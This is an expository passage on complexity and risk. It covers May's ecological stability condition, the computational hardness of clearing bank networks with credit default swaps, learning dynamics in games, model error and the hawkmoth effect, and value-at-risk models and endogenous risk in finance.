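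### May's condition for large systems

Ecologists had met a similar square root decades earlier. In 1972 Robert May asked whether a large community of species would return to equilibrium after a small disturbance, if the species affected one another at random. He found that it almost certainly would if

σ√(SC) < 1,

and almost certainly would not if σ√(SC) > 1. S is the number of species. C, the connectance, is the probability that one species directly affects another. σ is the standard deviation of the strengths of those effects, which are as likely to be positive as negative. The 1 is the rate at which each species would return to its normal numbers on its own.

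In a community of S species where each pair interacts with probability C, each species is affected by about SC others. Random effects of typical size σ add up to a total of typical size σ√(SC), and the community is stable if each species' own tendency to recover is stronger than this total. With C = 0.1, σ = 0.3 and a recovery rate of 1, the community is stable up to 111 species. The total is 0.3 × √10 = 0.95 for 100 species and 0.3 × √12 = 1.04 for 120.

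A system just past the limit can still be predicted for a while. In May's model, a small disturbance grows at a rate of about σ√(SC) − 1. With 120 species that rate is 0.04, so a disturbance takes about 18 time units to double, where one unit is roughly the time a species needs to recover on its own. With 400 species it doubles in less than one unit. The condition covers only small disturbances around one equilibrium. An unstable community leaves that equilibrium, but it may settle at another or cycle instead of collapsing.

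Species do not really affect one another at random. If foxes eat rabbits, more rabbits mean more foxes, but more foxes mean fewer rabbits. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out how such patterns change the limit:

| Effects within each pair of species | Stable if σ√(SC) is below | Most species if C = 0.1 and σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 111 |
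| One gains, the other loses (predator and prey) | 2.75 | 841 |
| Both gain or both lose (a mixture of pairs) | 0.61 | 41 |

Predators and prey dampen changes in each other's numbers, while two species that help each other amplify them. In a market, a supplier that raises its price when orders rise dampens the change, while two buyers that copy each other's orders amplify it. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026) gives the correction in a general form, σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < d, where ρ is the correlation between the effects that the two members of a pair have on each other, and d replaces the 1 to allow for other rates of recovery. The later published version of *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* adds that a predator–prey network can be stable at any size if its pairs are coupled tightly enough.

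Making a model more realistic can make stability less likely. When Allesina and Tang arranged predators and prey in a realistic food web, the largest community with at least an even chance of stability fell from 745 species to 295 in one set of simulations. Dividing a system into blocks can make it more stable. In May's example, 12 species with 15% of the possible links were almost never stable, but three separate groups of four species, with 45% of the possible links inside each group, were stable 35% of the time.

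The effect of complexity on stability also depends on the form of the interactions. In *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024) found that complexity makes a system of competing species less stable if a species' effect on itself grows faster with density than its effects on others, and more stable if its effects on others grow faster. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, a study of 116 real food webs, found no relationship between stability and S, C or σ. Counting agents and links is therefore a poor way to tell whether a particular system is stable.

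Thorne offers a stability test for a single known network. The test averages the two effects that each pair of species have on each other, keeping their signs. If one species raises another by 0.5 and the other lowers it by 0.4, the average is only 0.05, though each effect is much stronger. The system is certain to be stable if these averages, combined across the whole network, are too weak to overcome the slowest rate of recovery. A network that fails this test may still pass a more general one, which a computer can run efficiently. Both tests require measurements of how strongly each species affects every other.

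### Bank networks that are hard to calculate

Forecasting how a shock will affect banks can be difficult even if the regulator has every contract and knows every balance exactly. After a shock, some banks cannot pay their debts in full, which may leave their creditors unable to pay theirs. The clearing problem is to find what share of its debts each bank pays, so that all the payments are consistent.

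With ordinary debts, the regulator can easily work out which banks will fail. It first assumes that every bank can pay, finds which would still be unable to, recalculates with those banks in default, and repeats. Further defaults never help any bank, so the list of failed banks only grows, and the procedure takes at most as many rounds as there are banks.

Credit default swaps break this procedure. A swap pays its holder when a third party fails to pay its debts, so one bank's failure can rescue another. Suppose bank A owes bank B 1, and A's only asset is a swap that pays twice the share of B's debts that B leaves unpaid. B owes 1 to outsiders, and its only asset is A's debt. If bankruptcy costs nothing, both banks pay two thirds of what they owe. If bankruptcy destroys half of a failed bank's assets, no set of payments is consistent. If A pays in full, B does too, so the swap pays nothing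 and A has no money to pay B. If A fails, B fails too and can pay only a third of its debt, so the swap pays 4/3, which is enough for A to pay in full.

*The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston, 2017) proves that when bankruptcy is costly, deciding whether a network has a solution is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. When bankruptcy costs nothing, a solution always exists, but finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete, about as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general two-player game. Computer scientists know no fast method for either problem and generally doubt that one exists. Deciding just whether a particular bank could default is also hard.

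The proofs build logic circuits out of banks. A bank that pays more than three quarters of its debts stands for "true", one that pays less than a quarter stands for "false", and swaps connect the banks into logic gates. A fast method of clearing any bank network would therefore also solve any circuit quickly.

Accepting rougher answers helps surprisingly little. Dohn, Hansen and Klinkby (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for the Clearing Problem in Financial Networks*, showed that the clearing problem without bankruptcy costs stays hard even when each bank's payment rate may differ by about 10 percentage points from the rate implied by the other banks' payments. Čertík (2026), in *Approximate clearing in financial networks with credit default swaps*, proved that, under less strict definitions of an acceptable answer, the problem stays hard up to an error of about 25 points and becomes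 easy above about 28. An error that large would make the answer useless for most stress tests.

These are worst-case results. If computer scientists are right about these classes of problem, no fast method works for every possible network. The results do not show that any actual banking system is one of the difficult cases, or that a slower method could not handle the systems that exist. One European Central Bank framework covers 144 banks, which gives about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations of defaults, far too many to try them all. But Schuldenzucker and colleagues point out that if few banks are reference entities, fixing the payment rates of those few makes the rest of the problem simple. General-purpose optimization software has also worked well on such networks, though there is no guarantee that it will keep working as the contracts change.

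The problem is hard because of naked swaps, which a bank holds without also holding a matching debt of the reference entity. Without them, a bank never gains from another's failure, and repeating a simple calculation finds an answer for 144 banks, accurate to one percentage point, in at most 14,400 steps. Schuldenzucker and colleagues argue that capital requirements and central clearing houses would probably leave the problem hard, because neither removes the dependence on the reference entity. A regulator that cannot calculate the outcome could therefore build resilience or ban naked swaps, as the European Union has already done for swaps on government debt.

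### From theorems to policy

The structure of interactions can matter more than the number of players, so these results do not show that a market with thousands of agents must be unpredictable. Sanders and colleagues drew payoffs at random, and in their games every player's choice affects every other player. Real interactions have more structure.

*A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) classifies how learning unfolds in games with two players and two moves each. Players who adapt quickly soon settle if one move is clearly better or if both gain from coordinating. Their play can cycle or become chaotic if each best response provokes another, as when one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Chaos can therefore arise with only two agents, and having many agents need not cause it. *On the Stability of Learning in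 Network Games with Many Players* (2024) considers agents that interact only with their neighbours in a network. The amount of random exploration they need for learning to settle depends on the structure of the network, not on the total number of agents. In a ring, for example, each agent has two neighbours however many agents join.

Memory loss can restore stability, as the condition α/β > √(e(p − 1)) implies, but the players' behaviour may then be predictable because they have learned so little. Pangallo and colleagues found that players who forget quickly or respond weakly to payoffs may settle on choosing almost at random, far from the game's equilibrium.

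The most important objection is that a regulator may not need to know the exact path a system will take. Forecasters cannot say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but climatologists can say that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, nobody can predict the logistic map for long from an imprecise starting value, but from almost any starting value it averages 0.5 in the long run and is above 0.9 about a fifth of the time.

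Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, describe a case in which agents learn. Travellers choose between two roads that slow down as more people use them. If x is the share on the first road and b is the share at which both roads cost the same, the share in the next round is

x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b))).

The number a is larger if there are more travellers or if each reacts more strongly to cost. If a is at most 2/(b(1 − b)), the share settles at b. Above that, the share may cycle or, if a is large enough, become chaotic, but its long-run average is still b.

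The average of x, the share, converges on the equilibrium b because each round changes ln(x/(1 − x)) by exactly −a(x − b). If x stayed above b on average, this quantity would fall without limit, and it would rise without limit if x stayed below. It does neither, because x never stays close to 0 or 1. Metaxas and Sapsis add travellers' changing beliefs about the risk of a rare disaster on one road, and the averages still converge on the equilibrium.

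An average can be correct and still leave out most of the harm. When b = 0.6, the limit on a is about 8.3. If a = 12, the share ends up alternating between about 24% and 96%. It averages 60%, as it would at equilibrium, but travellers' average cost is 54% higher because most of them are on the crowded road in each round. A bridge that can carry only 90% of the traffic would be overloaded every second round. A regulator concerned about disasters needs to predict how often extremes occur, which an average alone does not show.

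Even the averages may depend on history. Sanders and colleagues found several possible equilibria when payoffs are positively correlated and memories are long, so the starting point determines where play ends up. Some games looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so even a long record could have misled an observer about what came next. Climate statistics are useful only while the climate is stable, and a market's statistics can change whenever its agents receive new software.

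### What can be measured

An operator can measure how fast small differences grow by running a test copy of a system twice, with one tiny change in the second run, and tracking the gap. Suppose a change of 0.1% in orders becomes a gap of 6.4% after 12 hours. The gap has doubled six times, or once every two hours. At that rate, an operator who starts with the same precision and can tolerate an error of 10% can predict about 13 hours ahead. Agents that choose partly at random will diverge even without the change, so the operator also needs to compare pairs of unaltered runs. Researchers have measured such divergence among AI agents, and ecologists have found chaos in plankton. A live market cannot be run twice, so the estimate has to come from a simulation or from similar moments in the past.

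Transaction records show who deals with whom, which gives S and C. It usually takes an experiment, such as changing one agent's orders and watching the others respond, to find σ and whether the effects within a pair reinforce or oppose each other. May's formula is still useful for comparing a system with its own past. If the number of agents doubles while C and σ stay the same, σ√(SC) rises by 41%. Halving C would then return it to its original value.

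An operator can measure the speed of adaptation by changing a price and recording how far agents shift their orders and how soon they stop responding to old results. This is probably the most practical of the three measurements, because the operator can also limit that speed. In the two-road model, the swings would be smaller if only some of the travellers could switch in each round. Limiting how much each agent may change its orders between rounds could reduce a market's swings in the same way, and the operator could impose the limit without forecasting anything.

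## Model error: when more detail makes a risk estimate worse

The formula for the forecast horizon assumes that the forecaster has the right equations and that only the starting measurements are off. Risk analysts rarely have the right equations. They usually hope that a nearly correct model will give nearly correct probabilities, and they often add detail to bring the model closer to the truth. Relying on a nearly correct model can make an estimate worse, and so can adding detail to it.

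### A slightly wrong model of a fish pond

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, use an imaginary pond to show how a small error in a model's structure can ruin its probabilities. Let r be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster uses the logistic map and expects next week's share to be y = 4r(1 − r). The true share is slightly lower, and the equation for it simplifies to

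next week's r = y − 0.02y(1 − y).

The correction is never more than 0.005, or 0.5% of the pond's capacity. If r starts at exactly 0.3, the forecaster's model gives 0.022 after four weeks, and the true share is 0.025. After eight weeks, the model gives 0.448, and the true share is 0.345.

The forecaster can't measure r exactly, so a single number would be a poor forecast even with the right equation. The usual remedy is to forecast probabilities. The forecaster takes 1,024 starting values consistent with the measurement, runs the model from each, and counts how many results fall in each of 32 equal ranges. Doing this with the true equation would give trustworthy probabilities, even though the pond is chaotic. The forecaster's probabilities match those well after two and four weeks, but by week eight the two distributions hardly overlap, and the forecaster is confident of outcomes that won't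 happen.

Frigg and colleagues repeated the calculation from 2,048 random starting points. At eight weeks, the forecaster's probabilities were roughly right in about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as wrong as in the first case.

The four-week forecasts still look good enough to bet on, so the forecaster opens a casino. Gamblers bet on which of the 32 ranges r will be in four weeks later. A winning bet pays 1/p times the stake, where p is the forecaster's probability for that range. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each. The first always bets a tenth of their money on ranges with a probability above 1/2, the second on ranges with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down to the ninth, who bets on ranges with a probability below 1/256. After 2,500 rounds, seven gamblers have at least £10,000 each and two are broke.

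The simulation then gave the casino £1 million and ran it from each of the 2,048 starting points. Most of the casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds, and the last survived for 40. The gamblers won because the odds were wrong, not because they knew more than the casino. If the model gives a 2% chance to an event whose true chance is 4%, a £1 bet pays £50 and is worth £2 on average. Unlike an insurer, the casino charges no margin, but an ordinary margin wouldn't cover a twofold error.

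Frigg and colleagues conclude that even the slightest structural error compromises a nonlinear model's ability to give probabilities good enough to base decisions on. They call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, and want the burden to be on modellers to show that their models don't have this problem.

### Whether the pond is typical

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) reject this general conclusion in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*. Frigg and colleagues support it with theorems about structural stability. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations preserves the overall pattern of its behaviour. It is unstable if, however small the changes allowed, at least one of them alters that pattern. Most of the changes may still preserve the pattern, and none of them has to cause a large error. For example, the solar system is structurally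 unstable, but astronomers predict its behaviour very well.

Nabergall and colleagues also argue that the pond example is contrived. Frigg and colleagues count two models as close if their forecasts for the next step never differ by much. Any change to a model passes this test if it is small enough, so the models close to the logistic map include some that soon diverge from it and others that never do. The critics see no reason to think that the errors in weather or climate models resemble the one in the pond example.

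The pond is probably less unusual in this respect than they suggest. The logistic map doubles errors each week on average, so an error of 0.005 in the first week would grow to about 0.005 × 2⁷ = 0.64 by week eight, whatever its source. In a chaotic system, a model error acts like a new measurement error at every step. The forecaster allowed for measurement error by spreading out the starting values but did not allow for model error, so the forecast understated the uncertainty.

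The danger therefore applies to forecasts that approach the prediction horizon of a chaotic system, but many decisions don't need forecasts that far ahead. Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, points out that small differences in the solar system take about five million years to grow by a factor of e. Newton's theory gets the orbit of Mercury wrong, but after a century the error is only about a fortieth of the apparent width of the moon.

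Some decisions depend on averages, which may stay accurate despite a model error. Nabergall and colleagues say that climate projections are meant to show how averages would change under different scenarios, whatever the starting conditions. The pond example offers some support, because the right and wrong probabilities begin to look alike again by weeks 16 and 32, as both approach the pond's long-run pattern. Frigg and colleagues reply that nobody can count on this, since two similar models may have different long-run patterns.

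The practical record is mixed. Climate modellers find that most small changes to a model's structure make little difference. But seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached the United States in 2012, the main European weather model predicted landfall in New York, while the main American one predicted the storm would head out to sea. The difference between the models mattered more than uncertainty about the starting conditions. Nabergall and colleagues therefore want people to judge each model on evidence about that model and the decision it serves. Frigg and Smith, who co-wrote the original work, maintain in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022) that the criticisms fail and that structurally unstable models face limits in principle. Even if they are right, a regulator would still need to find out how large the errors are at the relevant lead time.

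### When doubt about the argument exceeds the estimate

For very small probabilities, model error can matter without any chaos. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a calculated risk is the probability of a disaster if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

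Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. It looks careful, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the reader still thinks a catastrophe unlikely and puts the risk at one in a thousand. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report's authors refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would fall by only 0.1%. A reader who wants a better estimate has to examine the chance of a flaw and what would happen if there were one.

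A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers don't need to be retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though a mistake can kill. Because an argument can fail in several places, Ord and colleagues split P(A) into the chances that the background theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. If each is 99.9%, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.3%.

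The correction matters much less for ordinary risks. The first event tree for the imaginary cooling plant gave 0.00005 accidents a year. If there is a 1% chance that a shared electrical supply makes the true figure 0.0005, the average rises only to 0.0000545.

A flaw in a moderate estimate could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than reported, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion and too low by far more. The result is also very sensitive to P(X|not A), and the value of one in a thousand is a guess. If it were one in a million instead, the total would be only two in a billion. Any dispute about the result should therefore be about P(X|not A), which the formula can't supply.

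A second argument can greatly lower the risk estimate if its flaws are independent of the first argument's. Two such arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, would both fail one time in a million. If the risk when both fail is still one in a thousand, the total falls to about two in a billion. But arguments, like the pump and valve, can share a cause of failure. If there is also a one in ten thousand chance that both rest on the same mistaken theory, the total is about one in ten million, fifty times higher.

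### Adding detail

Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates* that building a more detailed model, a natural response to a structural error, generally makes the output more uncertain. A model's effective dimension depends on how many of its parameters noticeably influence the result and how much they interact. A model with 50 parameters has a low effective dimension if three of them account for nearly all the spread in its output and their effects simply add together. The dimension is higher if the effect of one parameter depends on the values of several others.

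To measure this, Puy and colleagues split the variance of a model's output into the shares due to each parameter alone and to combinations of parameters. Using statistical theory and series of increasingly complex models from epidemiology, agriculture and energy, they found that added detail generally raised the effective dimension, and that models with higher effective dimensions tended to give more uncertain estimates.

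Suppose tests of the cooling plant's valve as a whole give its failure rate to within a factor of two. An engineer who wants more detail might instead calculate the rate as the product of four other rates, each also known to within a factor of two. If their errors are independent, the product is known only to within a factor of about four.

Extra parameters also make it harder to estimate a model's uncertainty. *Mind the hubris* (2022) explains this with geometry. If two parameters each range from a low to a high value, their possible combinations fill a square, and a circle drawn inside it leaves 21% of the area in the corners. With three parameters, a sphere leaves 48% of a cube in the corners, and with ten the share is 99.8%. In the corners, several parameters are far from their middle values at once, so an analyst who varies one parameter at a time never reaches them. Trying every combination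 of three values per parameter takes 59,049 runs for ten parameters and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Large models are slow to run, so analysts may explore only a small part of the space and report a range that is too narrow.

An estimate with a wider range can be the better one. A simple model may look precise only because it leaves out something uncertain, as the first event tree left out the shared supply. Adding the supply introduces a poorly known parameter but removes a tenfold error. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers suggest calculating the effective dimension after each upgrade to check whether the model is still precise enough for policy. They also say the burden of proof is now on modellers who believe that detail improves accuracy.

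Weather forecasters can meet that burden. Nabergall and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in forecasts to better representation of physical processes and the rest to better knowledge of starting conditions.

In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) built a model of the Austrian economy with millions of separate households, firms and other agents, using national accounts, census records and data on trade between industries. They compared its forecasts with those of two standard kinds of model, for periods outside the data used to set it up. A vector autoregression extrapolates from how a few economic series have moved together in the past, while a DSGE model derives the path of the economy from the choices of a few representative decision makers. The agent-based model was competitive with both at forecasting quantities such as economic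 growth and inflation.

The model therefore produced useful forecasts even with millions of agents, though simpler models remained useful for headline figures. The main benefit of the detail was that the model could also forecast individual industries, including the effects of Austria's COVID-19 lockdowns. Good forecasts of growth in ordinary quarters are weak evidence of how well the model would predict a rare collapse.

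Puy and colleagues are most concerned about models that grow more detailed without any data to check them against, as models of rare disasters usually do. Weather forecasters and economists soon learn whether their forecasts were right, so they can remove details that don't help.

### When equally good models lead to different actions

Models that fit past observations about equally well can imply very different laws, as an old problem in astronomy shows. Kepler held that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which implies that gravity weakens with the square of distance. If the sun were at the centre of the ellipse instead, gravity would grow in proportion to distance. Dethier explains that astronomers could hardly distinguish the two orbits with seventeenth-century instruments. He calls a conclusion safe if it would still follow after replacing the model's assumptions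 with others that the evidence also makes fairly likely. The inverse-square law was true, and Newton had better evidence for it, but it was not safe when derived from Kepler's ellipses.

For a regulator, the choice of action is the conclusion that has to be safe. In the imaginary market for purchasing agents, free entry was better than caps only if the probability of a cascade was below about 1%. Suppose one model puts that probability at 0.5% and another at 5%, so that free entry is better under the first model and caps are better under the second. If both models fit the market's history equally well and rest on reasonable assumptions, the regulator can't justify free entry by citing the first.

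The regulator can still compare how much benefit it would lose by trusting the wrong model. Choosing caps gives up 10.4 units if the first model is right, while choosing free entry gives up 76 if the second is right. Caps are therefore the safer choice unless the regulator has good reason to think the first model is more than about seven times as likely to be right as the second.

When several models are about equally accurate, it can sometimes help to compare the decisions they would have led to in the past. *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (Kale, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasts of wind power, road traffic and weather, choosing from 1,080 configurations of one type of neural network. For each lead time, it kept the models whose errors were close to the lowest, fed their forecasts into a decision procedure, such as one for scheduling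 wind power, and picked the model that had led to the best decisions on past data. Compared with using the most accurate model, this improved decision results by 18.4% for wind power six hours ahead and 27.2% for 24 hours ahead. For weather, the gain was 22.8% at three days and 34.1% at five. Averaging the models' forecasts gained only 7–12%, and picking one of them at random made decisions worse.

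The gains grew with lead time in all three applications, so the choice between nearly equal models matters more as forecasts become harder. But the method needs many past decisions with known results, which regulators of rare disasters, unlike wind farm operators, don't have. Kale and colleagues also haven't tested it on systems whose behaviour can change over time, such as markets.

Where no such record exists, a regulator can treat disagreement between models about which action to take as a sign to rely on them less. The regulator can check for this disagreement before any disaster, both in models of banks and in an ensemble of models for AI risk. It should decide what counts as a good fit before seeing which action each model favours, or a company could find a reason to discard the models it dislikes. Each model's assumptions also need some evidence. Otherwise an opponent could always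 build a model that matches the past and predicts a catastrophe, much as Nabergall and colleagues could fit almost any behaviour into the neighbourhood of the logistic map.

Forecasts may also disagree at only one lead time. When the two hurricane forecasts diverged, New York had reason to start preparations that were easy to reverse, but no reason to ignore later forecasts as the storm approached.

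Agreement among models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the models may share a wrong assumption. A hundred event trees that all treat the pump and valve as independent will all give 0.00005 and be wrong by a factor of ten. Before relying on agreement, a regulator should ask for at least one model from a team that started from different assumptions.

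## Finance: how risk models performed when markets changed

Banks have used competing risk models on the same markets for decades, and daily prices soon show how a forecast turned out. Finance therefore has better evidence than most fields of how risk models perform when conditions change. The people whose behaviour the models describe also read the forecasts and act on them.

### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should have only a small, specified chance of exceeding over a set period. A $100 million portfolio with a one-day 99% VaR of $2.7 million should lose more than $2.7 million on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year.

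The simplest way to calculate it is to assume that returns follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits one to 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of US shares, from 2015 to 2022. The average return was 0.031% and the standard deviation 1.187%. In a normal distribution, 1% of results lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so

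VaR = 2.33 × 1.187% − 0.031% ≈ 2.7%.

Value at risk (VaR) at the 99% level does not measure how large losses will be on the worst 1% of days. International rules on banks' trading risks have relied on daily 99% VaR since 1996. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets those rules, proposed replacing it with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. If returns are normally distributed, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. The change matters only if extreme losses are larger than a normal distribution implies.

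### Losses of 25 standard deviations

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs announced that its flagship hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, explained that it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators took this to mean that such an event should happen once in 100,000 years.

*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates that, under a normal distribution, a loss of at least 25 standard deviations has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸ on any day. Such a loss should happen once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. A faulty model is a much more plausible explanation for a loss of this size than bad luck.

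Nassim Taleb makes the same argument formally in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), using an earlier case. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners said in their defence that the loss was a ten-standard-deviation event. Taleb tests the assumption of a normal distribution with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. A normal distribution gives such a loss a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ a day. Suppose an observer starts at a million to one in favour of the normal distribution, and the only alternative gives the loss a probability of 2 in 10,000. After the loss, the odds are more than 20 trillion to one against the normal distribution.

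The table compares the normal distribution with a fat-tailed alternative, in which extreme results are much more common. The alternative is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation as the normal. In its tail, doubling the size of a loss makes it only about eight times rarer.

| Loss of at least | Normal distribution: once in | Fat-tailed distribution: once in |
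|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 44 days | 49 days |
| 5 standard deviations | 14,000 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 standard deviations | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 19 years |
| 25 standard deviations | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 295 years |

Some fat-tailed distributions make such a day far more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely, as the last row shows. Dowd and colleagues dismiss fat tails as irrelevant because even a probability 10¹⁰⁰ times higher would still be negligible, but that argument doesn't cover these distributions. Several such days in a row would still be very unlikely if the days were independent, but turbulent days tend to cluster.

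The standard deviation of returns can also change. For JP Morgan's shares, the daily figure was 1.0% before the 2008 crisis and 5.2% during it. A 10% fall in one day is ten standard deviations by the earlier figure but fewer than two by the later one. The losses of 2007 are overwhelming evidence against a normal distribution with a standard deviation estimated in calm markets, but they don't show that every statistical model would have failed.

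### How far the standard models disagree

Banks have better models than a fixed bell curve, but those models can give very different answers. Danielsson, James and colleagues measured this disagreement in *Model Risk of Risk Models* (2014; journal version 2016). They collected daily prices from 1970 to 2012 for 439 large US financial companies, along with indexes such as the S&P 500. For each day, they calculated the 99% VaR by six common methods, each based on the previous 1,000 trading days, and divided the highest forecast by the lowest. This "risk ratio" is 1 when the models agree perfectly.

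For the S&P 500, the ratio averaged 1.76 between 1974 and 2012. It peaked at between 2.0 and 2.2 in each of four recessions from 1980 to 2001. It reached 4.7 during the LTCM crisis, 6.7 in the recession of 2007–09, and 9.5 around the stock market crash of October 1987. At a ratio of 9.5, a bank that must hold capital in proportion to its VaR could need $1 billion under one accepted model and $9.5 billion under another.

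The crisis figures are single-day peaks, so comparing them with a long-run average exaggerates the difference. For a fairer comparison, Danielsson and colleagues built 1,000 random portfolios from the 100 largest institutions and compared the average ratio in each crisis or recession with the average over the previous 12 months. The ratio was higher in every episode except the 1990 recession, and the increase was statistically significant for 1987, 1998 and 2008.

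A small example shows how the models come apart. Suppose returns have had a standard deviation of 1% for years, and the market then falls 10% in a day. A moving average gives each of the last 1,000 days equal weight, so the estimated variance rises from 1 to

(999 × 1 + 100)/1,000 ≈ 1.1,

and the VaR rises only from 2.3% to 2.4%. An exponentially weighted average counts recent days more heavily. With the usual settings, its new variance is

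0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 100 = 6.94,

which raises the VaR to 6.1%. Two models that agreed the day before now differ by a factor of 2.5. The second is right if the turbulence continues, and the first is nearly right if it was a single bad day. Nobody can tell which from the data available that evening.

This ratio is a poor way to foresee a crisis, although a regulator could calculate it every day. Danielsson and colleagues found that the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, helped predict the ratio, but not vice versa. A rising ratio indicates that the models are becoming unreliable in turbulence that has already begun.

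The Basel Committee's 2013 proposal was meant to improve the measure but made the disagreement worse. It combined expected shortfall with overlapping ten-day periods, which raised the average ratio for the S&P 500 from 1.76 to 2.63. Most of the increase came from the overlap, which counts each extreme day up to ten times.

### When a shared limit forces everyone to sell

All six models treat risk as exogenous, meaning that shocks come from outside the market. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) argue that the most damaging risk is endogenous, created by market participants reacting to one another and to risk forecasts.

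Their illustration is the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed so much on its opening day in June 2000 that it had to close. If a thousand people walk independently, the chance that they all fall into step is practically zero. But when the bridge moves slightly, everyone shifts their weight at the same moment to keep their balance, which pushes the bridge further and makes them shift again. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly as the number of people rose to 156, then increased sharply with ten more.

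A limit on VaR can have the same effect on a market. Suppose a fund must keep its one-day 99% VaR at or below $5 million. If the standard deviation of daily returns is 2%, it may hold shares worth up to

5/(2.33 × 0.02) ≈ $107 million,

and it holds $100 million. Bad news then raises the measured standard deviation to 2.5%. The fund may now hold only $86 million, so it sells $14 million of shares. If only one fund does this, prices hardly move. If hundreds of funds have similar holdings and the same limit, they all sell at once. Prices fall, and the measured standard deviation rises to perhaps 3%. Each fund may now hold only $72 million and has to sell again. Every fund has followed a sensible rule, and together they have produced the volatility that the rule was meant to protect them from.

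Danielsson and Shin find this loop in the crash of 1987. Many investors then used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling shares as their prices fall. Funds worth about $100 billion, roughly 3% of the market, formally followed it. Between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October, the market fell by about 10%. The strategy required sales of $12 billion, but investors had sold only about $4 billion by the weekend. They still had the rest to sell when the market opened on Monday, the day of the crash. The strategy relied on buyers always being available, and they weren't when so many investors tried to sell at once.

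*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) isolates the effect of the limit by modelling financial institutions that don't mind risk. Any caution they show comes from a rule that their VaR may not exceed their capital. Changes in other investors' demand would by themselves give prices an annual volatility of 40%. When the institutions have plenty of capital, they absorb these changes and volatility stays below that level. When losses have used up much of their capital, the limit forces them to sell, and volatility rises well above it. Unrelated assets also begin to move together, because the same institutions are selling them. The model shows that a VaR limit alone is enough to produce the loop, but not how much of any real crash the limit caused.

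Low measured risk can be misleading. In good times, financial institutions' own buying keeps price volatility low, which lowers their measured value at risk (VaR) and lets them borrow to buy more. A risk forecast based on those prices is therefore lowest while the system is becoming more fragile.

British life insurers normally had to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. Regulators suspended this test for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and loosened it in 2002 to prevent forced sales of shares.

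Software that trades for many firms could speed up such loops. On his website Models and Risk, Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics argues that firms relying on a few similar AI systems may react to a shock in the same way, and that stress that once took days or weeks to unfold could now take minutes or hours. He reasons from this mechanism rather than from measurements of AI traders, though simpler automated trading contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010. He also thinks AI could steady markets, depending on the objectives firms give it and the severity of the shock. If he is right about the speed, a crisis could be over before officials meet, so some of their emergency lending should start automatically.

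### Simple rules against complex ones

Because extra detail can make an estimate less certain, a rule that ignores most of the data sometimes does better.

Harry Markowitz's mean-variance method, published in 1952, calculates the mix of assets with the best balance of average return and variance. For 25 assets, it needs estimates of 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, which describe how each pair of assets moves together. The 1/N rule puts an equal share of the money into each asset, so it needs no estimates.

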